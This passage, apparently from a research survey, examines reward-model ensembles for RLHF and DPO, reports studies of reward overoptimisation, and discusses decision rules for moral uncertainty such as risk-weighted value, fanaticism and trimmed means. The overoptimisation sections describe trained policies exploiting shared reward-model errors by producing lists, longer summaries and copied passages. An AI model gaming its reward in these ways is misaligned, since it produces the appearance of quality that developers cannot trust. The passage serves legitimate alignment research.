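With 10 samples, a strange reply rarely turns up and selection works as intended, but with 10,000, one is almost certain to turn up and be selected. Taking the minimum over an ensemble would prevent this collapse if one member scored the strange replies at −2, but not if every member scored them at 5, because the minimum would then also be 5.

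### Five reward models against a gold standard

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a similar setup, with the 7-billion-parameter gold model and the random mislabelling described earlier. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and compared three ways of combining five reward models (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) with the average result of using a single reward model.

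In best-of-n sampling with correct labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30%, and none of them overoptimised. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the ensembles' gains reached about 75%, but the gold score eventually fell under the mean, though not under the minimum or the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues explain that one ensemble member's large overestimate can still raise the mean.

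The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum and penalising variance each reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final score.

Their most direct evidence that optimisation favours responses on which the members disagree comes from tracking the members' variance during training. With noisy labels, the variance grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. The smaller increase is weak evidence on its own, because the penalty directly targets variance. But the gold score also improved, which suggests that the responses the penalty discouraged were overrated.

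Most of the benefit came from the first four members. Performance improved noticeably from three to four members and hardly at all from four to five, roughly as expected from the $(1-\rho)/K$ term. Many values of the penalty constant worked.

The setup favoured ensembles in one respect, because random mislabelling does not push reward models in any particular direction. By contrast, if human raters consistently preferred long answers to correct ones, every member of the ensemble would learn the same preference, and their agreement would hide the error.

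### When the members share a mistake

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors shared by an ensemble's reward models by varying how much the models had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, two of which used human data, they then fine-tuned each language model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could build ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and ensembles whose members didn't.

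The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one of them selected the responses. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other models with the same pretraining scored those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. All three averages were 0.67 when there was only one summary to choose from.

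This is the optimizer's curse in real reward models, and a narrow ensemble misses much of it. The measured overestimate was 0.25 using models that shared the selector's pretraining and 0.53 using models that didn't. The true overestimate may be higher still, because all 25 models were trained on the same preference data.

Sharing less pretraining also produced better ensembles. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy:

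| Combining rule, largest models, best of 64 | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

A single reward model achieved 85.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging and more varied ensemble members, and caution added nothing. The mean was also at or near the top in most other comparisons. With the smallest models, the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better than the mean on summaries, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem there.

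This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the mean failed where cautious rules succeeded. The results may differ partly because one group optimised harder than the other. Choosing among 64 samples gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 for the 12,500 samples that Coste and colleagues used. The mean might have failed on summaries too with more samples.

Caution did not consistently do better in the reinforcement learning experiments, which involve much larger divergences. In one set of runs, a dialogue assistant was trained against the smallest reward models with a weak KL penalty, and the larger reward model then scored its responses. The average score was −0.35 after training against a single model. Training against five models with different pretraining raised it to 1.22 under the mean, but only to 0.64 under the standard-deviation penalty. When the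 five models shared their pretraining, the penalty did better than the mean, scoring 0.24 rather than 0.04. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, compare responses. Its comparisons showed more overoptimisation than the reward model's scores had, so an evaluator trained on the same preferences can also miss overoptimisation.

Some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. After training, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. In each case, training against the ensemble's mean produced the same habits as training against individual members.

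No combining rule can detect errors like these. When all five members give a needlessly long summary a score of 4, each of the seven rules in the previous section returns 4, as it did for reply B. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but to underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy far from that data, where the members may all extrapolate the same trend.

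Developers therefore have a reason to make the members as different as they can, but pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute. Ensembles need less if their members share most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison between two such designs, one with separate linear output layers and one with separate low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights spread through the network. The adapters were more effective against reward hacking. The correlation formula would predict this if the adapters also make the members' errors less alike.

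### A guarantee for preference optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It uses the exact solution of the RLHF objective in reverse. If a policy $\pi$ is the solution for some reward, then that reward must be

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

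where $\beta$ is once again the weight on the KL penalty. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers train the policy directly. Removing the reward model doesn't remove overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

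Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, carried the minimum over to this setting and proved a guarantee for it. They divide the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and train one policy on each, with a modified loss that makes it more conservative about pairs it has rarely seen. The final model produces responses with probability

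$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell} \; \tilde\pi^{\ell}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)},$$

where $\tilde\pi^\ell$ is the policy trained on subset $\ell$, and $\zeta^\ell(x)$ puts the members' implied rewards on a common zero. Ignoring that adjustment, a response to which three members assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.001 gets a weight of 0.001. This is the same distribution that RLHF would produce if its reward were the minimum of the members' implied rewards.

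The theorem concerns how well the data must cover the possible responses. Suppose the policy a developer would like to match always gives one particular reply to a prompt, and this reply makes up a tenth of the data. The relevant coverage number is then 10. Bounds for standard DPO instead use the worst coverage number of any policy, which is 1,000,000 if some reply that nobody would want makes up one millionth of the data. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coverage number. Lower confidence bounds have the same advantage over raw scores, since the bound depends only on the uncertainty about good responses.

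The proof shows when the minimum is a lower confidence bound. If each member independently has a one-in-four chance of underestimating a reply's reward, all of them overestimate it with probability $0.75^L$, which is 24% for 5 members and 0.3% for 20. The calculation fails if the members tend to be wrong together, which is why Barla and colleagues train them on separate data. Coste and colleagues had given every member the full dataset, because less data makes each member less accurate. The theorem also accounts for this loss of accuracy, and the best number of members is the smallest that makes the minimum reliably pessimistic.

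For a single prompt with 100 possible replies and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires an ensemble of 43 members. In experiments on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, two or three were enough. Standard DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then declined, while the ensemble improved and levelled off. At its best, the ensemble beat the original Llama model on 76.1% of the prompts in an automated benchmark, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier methods designed to prevent overoptimisation. The earlier methods have guarantees for broader classes of models, but they require knowing the distribution that generated the responses, which developers often don't, for instance when the responses come from another company's model.

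Barla and colleagues proved their result only for the tabular case, with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate entry for each pair. The required data grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, which is far too much for ordinary text. A table also doesn't generalize from one response to another, so it can't learn a general preference for lists or long summaries. Real language models do generalize this way, and in the experiments all the ensemble members were adapters on the same pretrained model. The guarantee therefore covers errors from having too few comparisons, but doesn't address the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

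## Risk aversion across moral theories: the arguments for and against

If the five scores for reply A come from five moral theories and are all accurate, a cautious rule has no overestimate to correct. A developer who still prefers reply B needs another reason to give the dissenting theory more weight than its 20% credence. Philosophers have looked for such a reason mostly in an older debate about how to choose when the facts are uncertain.

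### Risk-weighted expected value

Lara Buchak's account of risk aversion is one of the leading ones in that debate. Her rule can be illustrated with reply A's mean. The reply scores at least 1 under every theory, and 5 points more than that under theories with a combined credence of 0.8, so its mean is 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. Buchak's rule keeps the scores but replaces the 0.8 with $r(0.8)$. The risk function $r$ rises from $r(0) = 0$ to $r(1) = 1$, and a risk-averse person's function lowers the probabilities in between.

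For $K$ theories, sort the scores from lowest to highest as $R_{(1)}, \dots, R_{(K)}$, and let $q_j$ be the combined credence of the theories from position $j$ upwards. The risk-weighted expected value is

$$f = R_{(1)} + \sum_{j=2}^{K} r(q_j)\,\big(R_{(j)} - R_{(j-1)}\big).$$

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of a fair coin that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. With $r(p) = p^2$, the gamble is worth 2.5 instead of its expected value of 5. With the same function, reply A is worth 1 + 0.64 × 5 = 4.2, more than reply B. B is worth 4 under any risk function because its scores are all equal. With $r(p) = p^3$, A is worth 3.56, less than B.

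Squaring gives the average score from drawing two theories at random according to their credences, with repeats allowed, and keeping the lower of the two scores. That average is 4.2. Cubing does the same with three draws, keeping the lowest score. The switch from A to B comes at an exponent of about 2.3, and neither the scores nor the credences determine which exponent a person should have.

Several of the earlier rules are special cases. CVaR at level $\alpha$ uses

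$$r(p) = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{p - (1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big),$$

which is zero up to $1-\alpha$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1.

| Rule | Risk function | $r(0.8)$ | Value of reply A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (MEC) | $p$ | 0.8 | 5 |
| Squared | $p^2$ | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Cubed | $p^3$ | 0.512 | 3.56 |
| 40% CVaR | 0 up to 0.6, then a straight line to 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| One-third quantile | 0 up to two thirds, then 1 | 1 | 6 |
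| Minimum | 0 for every $p$ below 1 | 0 | 1 |

The quantile raises the credence of 0.8 to 1, treating a probable good result as certain, so it puts A further ahead of B than the mean does. The entropic rule is not on the list because it leaves the credences unchanged and transforms the scores nonlinearly.

### Hedging does not require risk aversion

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's. The numbers below are totals of the welfare that matters on each view.

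| Option | Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | Charlotte's welfare counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan can be certain it is not the best option. MacAskill and Ord still think she should split it, because either alternative risks a grave wrong. Choosing such an option is moral hedging. MEC recommends it even without risk aversion, though it may look like caution.

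If Susan ranks the options by their minimum score, she should give everything to Anne, because 50 is higher than 49. If she instead scores each option by how far it falls short of the best option on each view, splitting has the highest minimum, at −2 against −50 for each alternative. MEC favours splitting either way. A cautious rule therefore depends on how the levels of two theories compare, while MEC depends only on the sizes of the differences.

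MacAskill and Ord's main argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is that people should handle moral uncertainty as they handle uncertainty about facts. Nobody uses one decision theory for necessary propositions and another for contingent ones, or one for biology and another for everything else, so they argue that it would be arbitrary to use a different one for moral propositions alone.

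MacAskill and Ord argue that it makes sense to speak of a moral theory's chances of being true, even if a true moral theory is necessarily true. They give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. The digit is also a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet.

They add the case of Sophie, who is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort classifying her doubt before she could order dinner, which seems absurd.

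Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* also defends hedging as a requirement of rationality, but starts from the claim that rational choice must follow from a person's beliefs about how choiceworthy the options really are. Tarsney also argues that the principles for comparing and combining theories should come from the content of the theories themselves. On that view, a single $f$ might not suit every set of principles.

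### If risk aversion about facts is permissible

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, and MacAskill and Ord take MEC to be its moral counterpart. However, the standard theory does not require risk neutrality. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, points out that a person whose utility is the square root of money will prefer $100 for certain (utility 10) to a coin toss for $200 (expected utility 7.1). This person is averse to risk but still maximises expected utility. Getting from the standard theory to MEC therefore requires the further premise that nobody should be averse to risk in moral value.

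MacAskill and Ord adopt risk neutrality only to keep the exposition simple. Their considered view is that people should maximise risk-weighted choiceworthiness if and only if Buchak's rule is correct for factual uncertainty. So for anyone who accepts Buchak's view, the defence of MEC becomes a defence of moral risk aversion.

Many people think it is permissible to be cautious when the facts are uncertain, even when lives are at stake. In one of Zhao's cases, an official can choose either a treatment with a 50% chance of saving all 1,000 infected people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, or one that will certainly save 400. The first saves 500 on average, yet choosing the second doesn't seem wrong. Zhao also quotes Chelsea Rosenthal, who holds that under moral uncertainty, too, it can be reckless to risk a moral catastrophe even when an equally large possible good offsets it in the expected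 value.

Against this, one could extend a reply that MacAskill and Ord make to a different objection, that MEC demands too much of people. They argue that demandingness is already a reason for lower credence in demanding theories, so including it in the decision rule would count it twice. Likewise, a catastrophe already has a very low score, and doubts about the theory behind that score already lower the credence, so there seems to be nothing left for a risk function to represent. Buchak's defenders can answer that it represents an attitude to how the possible results are spread, which is neither a score nor a credence. This answer is coherent, but it does not show that anyone ought to have that attitude.

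The parity argument supports using the same risk function for factual and moral uncertainty, so a developer who is risk-neutral about facts cannot use it to justify $p^3$ for moral theories. It also doesn't support reusing a penalty constant from the ensemble experiments, because the fact that a constant raises the gold score doesn't show how much expected value anyone should give up to avoid risk.

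### Long series of choices

Zhao argues that even people who may be averse to risk should almost always act as if they were neutral toward it. He addresses uncertainty about facts and sets aside options that violate moral constraints.

The first step of his argument is about preferences over whole series of decisions. If officials face the treatment choice 100 times and the results are independent, the risky treatment saves 50,000 people on average and the safe one saves 40,000. The chance that the risky treatment saves fewer is about 1.8%. (Zhao gives 2.8%, which also counts ties.) The average grows in proportion to the number of choices $n$, but the standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Zhao extends this to series in which every decision is different, provided that the results are independent and no single decision swamps the rest. Anyone whose utility function $U$ satisfies

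$$\lim_{x \to -\infty} U(x)\,e^{ax} = 0 \quad \text{for all } a > 0$$

will accept a long enough series of bets with positive expected value, even if they would turn down each bet on its own.

The second step connects the series to the individual choice. A person who considers each decision separately will choose the safe option every time, and so end up with a series he likes less than the alternative. Looking ahead doesn't help him, because he knows he will choose the safe option in the last decision, so he chooses it in the one before, and so on back to the first. Zhao concludes that he should settle on the best plan and keep to it.

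An old person with few decisions left could object that the series is now too short, and Zhao concedes the point for that person's own plan. In a second argument, he considers everyone's decisions together and asks which rule would be best if everyone followed it. One person can't control what others do, but Zhao replies that someone who breaks a rule they want everyone else to follow fails to treat others as equals.

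The condition on $U$ excludes the entropic rule, whose utility function is exponential. Under that rule, the value of several independent bets is the sum of their separate values. With $\beta = 1$, 100 independent copies of reply A are worth 258 and 100 copies of B are worth 400, so B ranks above A just as it does for a single copy. Zhao considers people who follow such a rule extraordinarily risk-averse. In one of his examples, a person would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

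Moral theories fail a different condition. Zhao notes that his argument doesn't extend to moral uncertainty, because the theory that is true on one occasion is also true on the next. The difference is large when a developer faces the choice between A and B 100 times and the same theory always dissents:

| | One choice | 100 choices, independent results | 100 choices, one theory true throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
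| Mean total for A | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Standard deviation for A | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that A does worse than B | 20% | about one in a million | 20% |
| Value of A with $r(p) = p^3$ | 3.56 | about 483 | 356 |
| Value of B | 4 | 400 | 400 |

In the last column, the whole problem is 100 times larger, so a risk-averse person who chose B once has no reason to change. Someone can therefore use the same risk function throughout and be nearly risk-neutral about facts but persistently cautious about moral theories. This is compatible with MacAskill and Ord's position, since they ask for one decision rule, not equal caution in practice.

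However, part of Zhao's argument still holds if different theories dissent on different occasions. Suppose each of the five is the dissenter for 20 of the 100 replies. Choosing A every time then gives a total of 80 × 6 + 20 × 1 = 500 whichever theory is true, so the series carries no moral risk. Choosing B every time gives 400. But a developer who applies $p^3$ or the minimum to each reply separately will choose B all 100 times and do worse according to all five theories.

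This is a serious problem for moral risk aversion in RLHF, where $f$ combines the scores one reply at a time. The objection assumes that, under each theory, good replies can make up for bad ones. They may not do so under a theory with an absolute prohibition, and someone with high credence in such a theory could still defend caution about each reply.

### The objection from comparisons between theories

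In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) uses a counterexample to argue against MEC and a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. He suggests that MEC fails because it falsely assumes that comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningful.

If he is right about the reason, the problem is worse for risk-weighted rules than for MEC. Risk-weighted rules sort scores from worst to best, which requires knowing whether a score on one theory is lower than a score on another. In Susan's case, changing where each theory's scale began changed the answer given by the minimum rule but not the one given by MEC.

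MacAskill and Ord reply that some comparisons between theories are obviously true. Peter Singer's view in *Famine, Affluence and Morality* differs from common-sense morality only in how much importance it gives to fighting global poverty. The two views agree about the wrongness of stealing, for example, and this shared judgement provides a common measure by which donating clearly matters more on Singer's view. MacAskill and Ord make the same point about utilitarianism and a variant that counts everyone's welfare except Richard Nixon's.

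These examples refute the claim that no comparison is ever meaningful. They help less in comparing a welfare principle with a duty not to deceive, because the two may share no judgement of that kind. MacAskill and Ord accept that some pairs of theories, perhaps including total and average utilitarianism, have no plausible common measure, and that MEC does not apply to them.

### Theories with enormous stakes

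Even when comparisons are available, a theory with very little credence can determine the choice if it assigns large enough values, which philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one room of a burning building. One person lies collapsed in the room on the right. The room on the left has four registered residents, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are still inside.

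A utilitarian theory with credence 0.99 favours the left room, where the expected number of people saved is two. A duty-based theory with credence 0.01 favours the right room, because the person there is in obvious and immediate danger.

| Option | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Duty-based theory (0.01) | MEC | $r(p) = p^2$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −199.98 | −10,000 |
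| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −21.86 | −1,000 |

Under all three rules, the robot goes right. The duty-based theory would decide the outcome under MEC with any credence above about 1 in 9,000, and under the minimum with any nonzero credence. Szabo and colleagues call both rules fanatical, though the minimum responds only to extreme low scores, so an optimistic theory with equally large positive scores would not affect it. Buchak's kind of risk aversion makes matters worse here, because squaring gives the duty-based theory a weight of $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%, which is twice its credence.

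MacAskill and Ord's main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. For instance, a person should give some credence to the existence of an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty should solve it for moral theories too. They also suggest that an absolutist theory may just rank options, in which case it does not assign enormous values to any of them.

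Baker examines whether departures from risk neutrality could provide the shared solution. In his example, a moderate theory with credence 0.99999 values the first option at 10 and the second at 5. A fanatical theory, with the remaining 0.00001, values the first at 5 and the second at 1,000,000. MEC favours the second option, at about 15 against 10. Squaring the probabilities reverses this, since the second option is then worth only 5.0001. But if the fanatical theory valued the second option at a trillion instead of a million, that option would be worth 105 even after squaring. A risk function that shrinks small probabilities without reducing them to zero therefore only raises the stakes that a fanatical theory needs to determine the choice.

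A function that does cut small probabilities to zero has other faults. Baker cites arguments that such rules treat a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as a safe gain, and that they either violate dominance or allow a series of trades to leave a person predictably worse off. Dominance is the principle that an option is better if it is better on some theories and worse on none. The 40% CVaR violates it by giving a value of 2.5 both to a reply with scores (1, 4, 4, 4, 4) and to one with scores (1, 4, 4, 4, 9), although the second is better on one theory and equal on the rest.

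Baker finds a utility function with an upper and a lower limit more promising. He tries $U(x) = 100\tanh(x/100)$, which barely changes small scores and never goes beyond 100 in either direction. The fanatical theory's million becomes 100 and no longer determines the choice. In the robot case, the function turns both of the duty-based theory's scores into almost exactly −100, so the utilitarian theory's small preference for the left room prevails. The function is risk-averse for gains, but for losses it has to curve the opposite way, towards risk seeking. Baker notes that this prevents fanaticism about losses.

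His first objection is that limits can hide real differences in stakes. Suppose one theory, with credence 0.49, assigns 100,000 to an option, and another, with credence 0.51, assigns 10,000 to the rival option. The function turns both numbers into 100, so the second theory's option is chosen. The robot's case is more extreme. Even if the credences are swapped, so that the duty-based theory has 0.99, the robot still goes left. The function nearly erases the difference between −1,000 and −10,000, and a theory with a credence of 1% determines the choice because its numbers are small.

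Baker's second objection is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether risk aversion is appropriate. If MEC is correct, ignoring a theory with infinite stakes is an infinitely large mistake, so the fanatical theory also dominates the choice between MEC and risk aversion. A defender could reply that people should follow the correct decision theory even if they are unsure of it. Baker mentions this reply but doesn't settle whether it works.

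Szabo and colleagues look for a solution in robust statistics instead. Their trimmed mean discards the lowest-scoring theories up to a combined credence of $k$, discards the highest-scoring theories up to the same limit, and averages the rest. With $k = 0.1$, it discards the duty-based theory, and the robot goes left because that option scores −1 and the alternative scores −2. The credence-weighted median gives the same result.

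A rule is $k$-fanatical if, for any set of theories and actions, someone could add theories with a combined credence of at most $k$ that would determine the ranking of the actions, overriding the original theories. MEC and the minimum are provably $k$-fanatical for every $k$ between 0 and 0.5. The trimmed mean prevents such overriding when the added theories' combined credence is at most its own $k$, but not when it is higher. The median is not $k$-fanatical for any $k$ below 0.5.

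But the median ignores stakes. Once a theory has more than half the credence, no other theory can affect the result, however much it has at stake. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this and lean towards trimming with a moderate $k$. For reply A, trimming a fifth from each end removes the dissenting theory and gives a score of 6, as the median does. Protection against fanaticism thus conflicts with moral risk aversion, because it takes weight from an outlying theory where risk aversion would add it. A developer who wants some of both must decide how much credence a theory needs before its low score can affect the result.

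### Giving reasons for a cautious choice

Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, objects to MEC on the ground that a government which imposes risks on people owes them its reasons. He imagines a government considering a pandemic lockdown. It has credence 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice that protects the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in a libertarian theory.

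| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | MEC | $p^2$ | $p^4$ | $p^5$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 10 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 | 20.3 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 0 |

MEC recommends a full lockdown. Van de Poel objects that the government could then justify the lockdown only by citing the calculation, because a weighted sum does not show the moral reasons behind the three theories. He considers the reply that people accept election results on procedural grounds, without asking for the reasons behind them. He answers that elections have a democratic mandate, which one decision-maker's credences lack. Another possible reply is that MEC makes the right decision more likely. He doubts this, and thinks that even if true it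 would not make up for the missing reasons.

The complaint seems too strong for hedges like Susan's. She can explain that splitting the drug saves both patients and falls only slightly short of the best option whether or not Charlotte's welfare counts. That explanation cites moral considerations rather than credences. The complaint has more force when the scores are close or the numbers are hard to defend.

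The minimum does better than MEC on this point, as van de Poel acknowledges, because a government can name the outcome it was trying to avoid. But it recommends no lockdown because of a libertarian theory with credence 0.2, and van de Poel rejects it for neglecting credences. Risk functions between the two extremes do not solve the problem either. With the same theories, scores and credences, raising the exponent changes the recommendation from a full lockdown to a partial one and then to none. A government that chose the fourth power would have to explain to its citizens why it had not chosen the second or the fifth.

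Van de Poel proposes deliberating instead of applying a formula. Decision-makers would weigh the reasons from all the theories together, imagine how each decision might look afterwards, and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable on any credible theory. That last step is close to taking the minimum across theories, except that it uses a cut-off for credibility instead of credences. He recognises that every option may be unacceptable on some theory. If decision-makers must still choose, he suggests that they look for the least unacceptable outcome, which again requires a way to compare the theories.

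## What the members of a set of reward models stand for

If a developer names one reward model "honesty" and another "kindness", their scores could still represent several things. They could be two rough estimates of a reply's overall quality. They could represent two moral theories, of which at most one is correct, or two groups of users who care about different things. Or they could measure honesty and kindness themselves, because the developer wants replies to have both. In each case, a cautious rule for combining the scores needs a different justification, and the weights on the scores mean something different.

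### Estimates, theories, people and requirements

| Each member represents | Its weight represents | Effect of taking the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of one target | How reliable the estimate is | Guards against overestimates |
| A moral theory | Credence that the theory is correct | The least favourable theory decides |
| A person or group | How much influence they should have | The least satisfied person decides |
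| A requirement | How much the requirement matters | The reply's weakest aspect decides |

The first row covers the ensembles that Coste and colleagues trained on one target. It also covers the case Hahami and colleagues consider when they lower a reward because of uncertainty in the reward model.

Two requirements can conflict and still both be correct, unlike two rival moral theories. Requirements are easy to mistake for moral theories because both can have ethical names and both can conflict. Utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids lying can't both be correct accounts of what makes an act right, so a person's credences in them can't add up to more than 1. But she can be certain both that replies should be honest and that they should be kind. When a reply is honest but unkind, she faces a trade-off, but she isn't uncertain about which standard is correct.

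The names of the reward models don't show which case applies. Someone who is certain of a moral theory with duties of both honesty and kindness would treat the two scores for a white lie as requirements of that theory. Someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on lying could treat the same two scores as the verdicts of rival theories.

People and theories are also easy to confuse. *Accounting for Context* (2026) reports that AI researchers have used the mathematics of moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups in a society. This may be a fair way to share influence, but the proportion of people who believe a theory is not the probability that it is correct. A group can also deserve influence over a system that affects its members even if their moral views are mistaken.

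### Thirteen principles and seven rules

Williams's experiment shows how requirements can be mistaken for moral uncertainty. His method, multi-objective reinforcement learning from AI feedback (MORLAIF), trains a separate preference model (another name for a reward model) on each of 13 principles, though he refers to 12: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. None of these is a moral theory, and a good reply can do well on nearly all of them.

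Williams began with a language model fine-tuned on example conversations, which wrote pairs of responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. GPT-3.5-Turbo then compared each pair once for every principle, with instructions to ignore other qualities of the responses. Williams trained one preference model on each principle's judgements and used the models' combined score as the reward for PPO. He applied the method to Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of GPT-2.

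He tried seven combining rules. Five were the minimum, its softened version, the median, the one-third quantile and the variance penalty. The sixth was a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression that predicted human choices. Only the sycophancy principle received a negative weight, because the responses people preferred tended to be more sycophantic. A negative weight makes sense if the weights describe what people reward, but not if they are credences, which can't be negative.

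The seventh rule, the Bernoulli-Nash function, takes the geometric mean:

$$f = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K} R_i\Big)^{1/K}.$$

Doubling one member's scores doesn't change how this rule ranks replies, so the members don't need a common unit. But their scores must be positive and have a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't supply. Reply A from the earlier example, with scores of (6, 6, 6, 6, 1), gets 4.19 and beats reply B, which gets 4. If every score were half a point lower, A would get 3.40 and lose to B's 3.5.

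The main baseline was a single preference model, trained on comparisons that each used a principle sampled from Anthropic's constitution for its models. Williams also included a control with 12 preference models that all shared this general objective. The control should distinguish the benefit of having many models from the benefit of giving each its own principle. Williams doesn't report how the control performed in his written account of the results, although he attributes MORLAIF's gains mainly to the separate principles.

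Crowdworkers held conversations in which they chose between responses from two models at each turn, with ties allowed. Over 4,238 comparisons, they preferred the MORLAIF version of Llama-2-7B to the single-model version by a large margin. In another 4,281 comparisons, a MORLAIF version that used the much smaller GPT-2-medium for its preference models did about as well as the single-model version. Both MORLAIF versions used the weighted sum, so the human study didn't compare combining rules. GPT-4-Turbo judged a wider range of models and also favoured MORLAIF, but the margin shrank as the language models got larger.

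The combined scores predicted human choices in the HH-RLHF test set about equally well under every rule Williams compared. He left the variance penalty out of this test because he expected it to affect only the size of the training steps, but it can also reverse a ranking, as it does for replies A and B. He then trained GPT-2-medium with each rule and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results. Every version beat the single-model baseline, and the differences between the rules were no larger than noise.

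This is useful evidence about ordinary chat, where a developer with similar principles and a similar model has little reason to spend much time choosing a rule. It is much weaker evidence about rival values, for three reasons.

Combining rules can only disagree when the scores conflict. If one reply scores higher than another on every principle, the mean, median, quantile and minimum will never rank it lower. Some of Williams's principles were strongly correlated, and he didn't select prompts on which they conflicted. Suppose two trained models do equally well on 95% of prompts, and one is better on all the rest. The better model will win 52.5% of comparisons overall. With 400 comparisons the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the difference would be hard to tell from noise.

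GPT-4-Turbo also judged only which response was better overall. A morally risk-averse rule sometimes picks a response that is worse by most standards to avoid one that a single theory condemns. To check whether a rule had done this, an evaluator would have to score the responses by that theory.

Finally, the experiment involved no credences, so it can't show whether someone with 20% credence in a theory should give it more than 20% of the weight, even if every rule produces equally popular replies.

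### A reply that is good in every respect

If the members stand for requirements, a cautious rule can be justified without appealing to error or moral risk. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive such a rule from the aim of producing replies that are good in every respect, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

They call a reply good on property $i$ if a labeller would prefer it to a reference reply. With $R_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference reply's score, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of this as $\sigma(R_i(x,y) - R_i^{\text{ref}}(x))$. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and reply, the probability that the reply is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. RLHF multiplies the reference policy by an exponential of the reward, so a developer who wants to weight replies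 by this probability should use its logarithm as the reward:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(R_i(x,y) - R_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces replies as the reference policy would if it kept only those judged good on every property.

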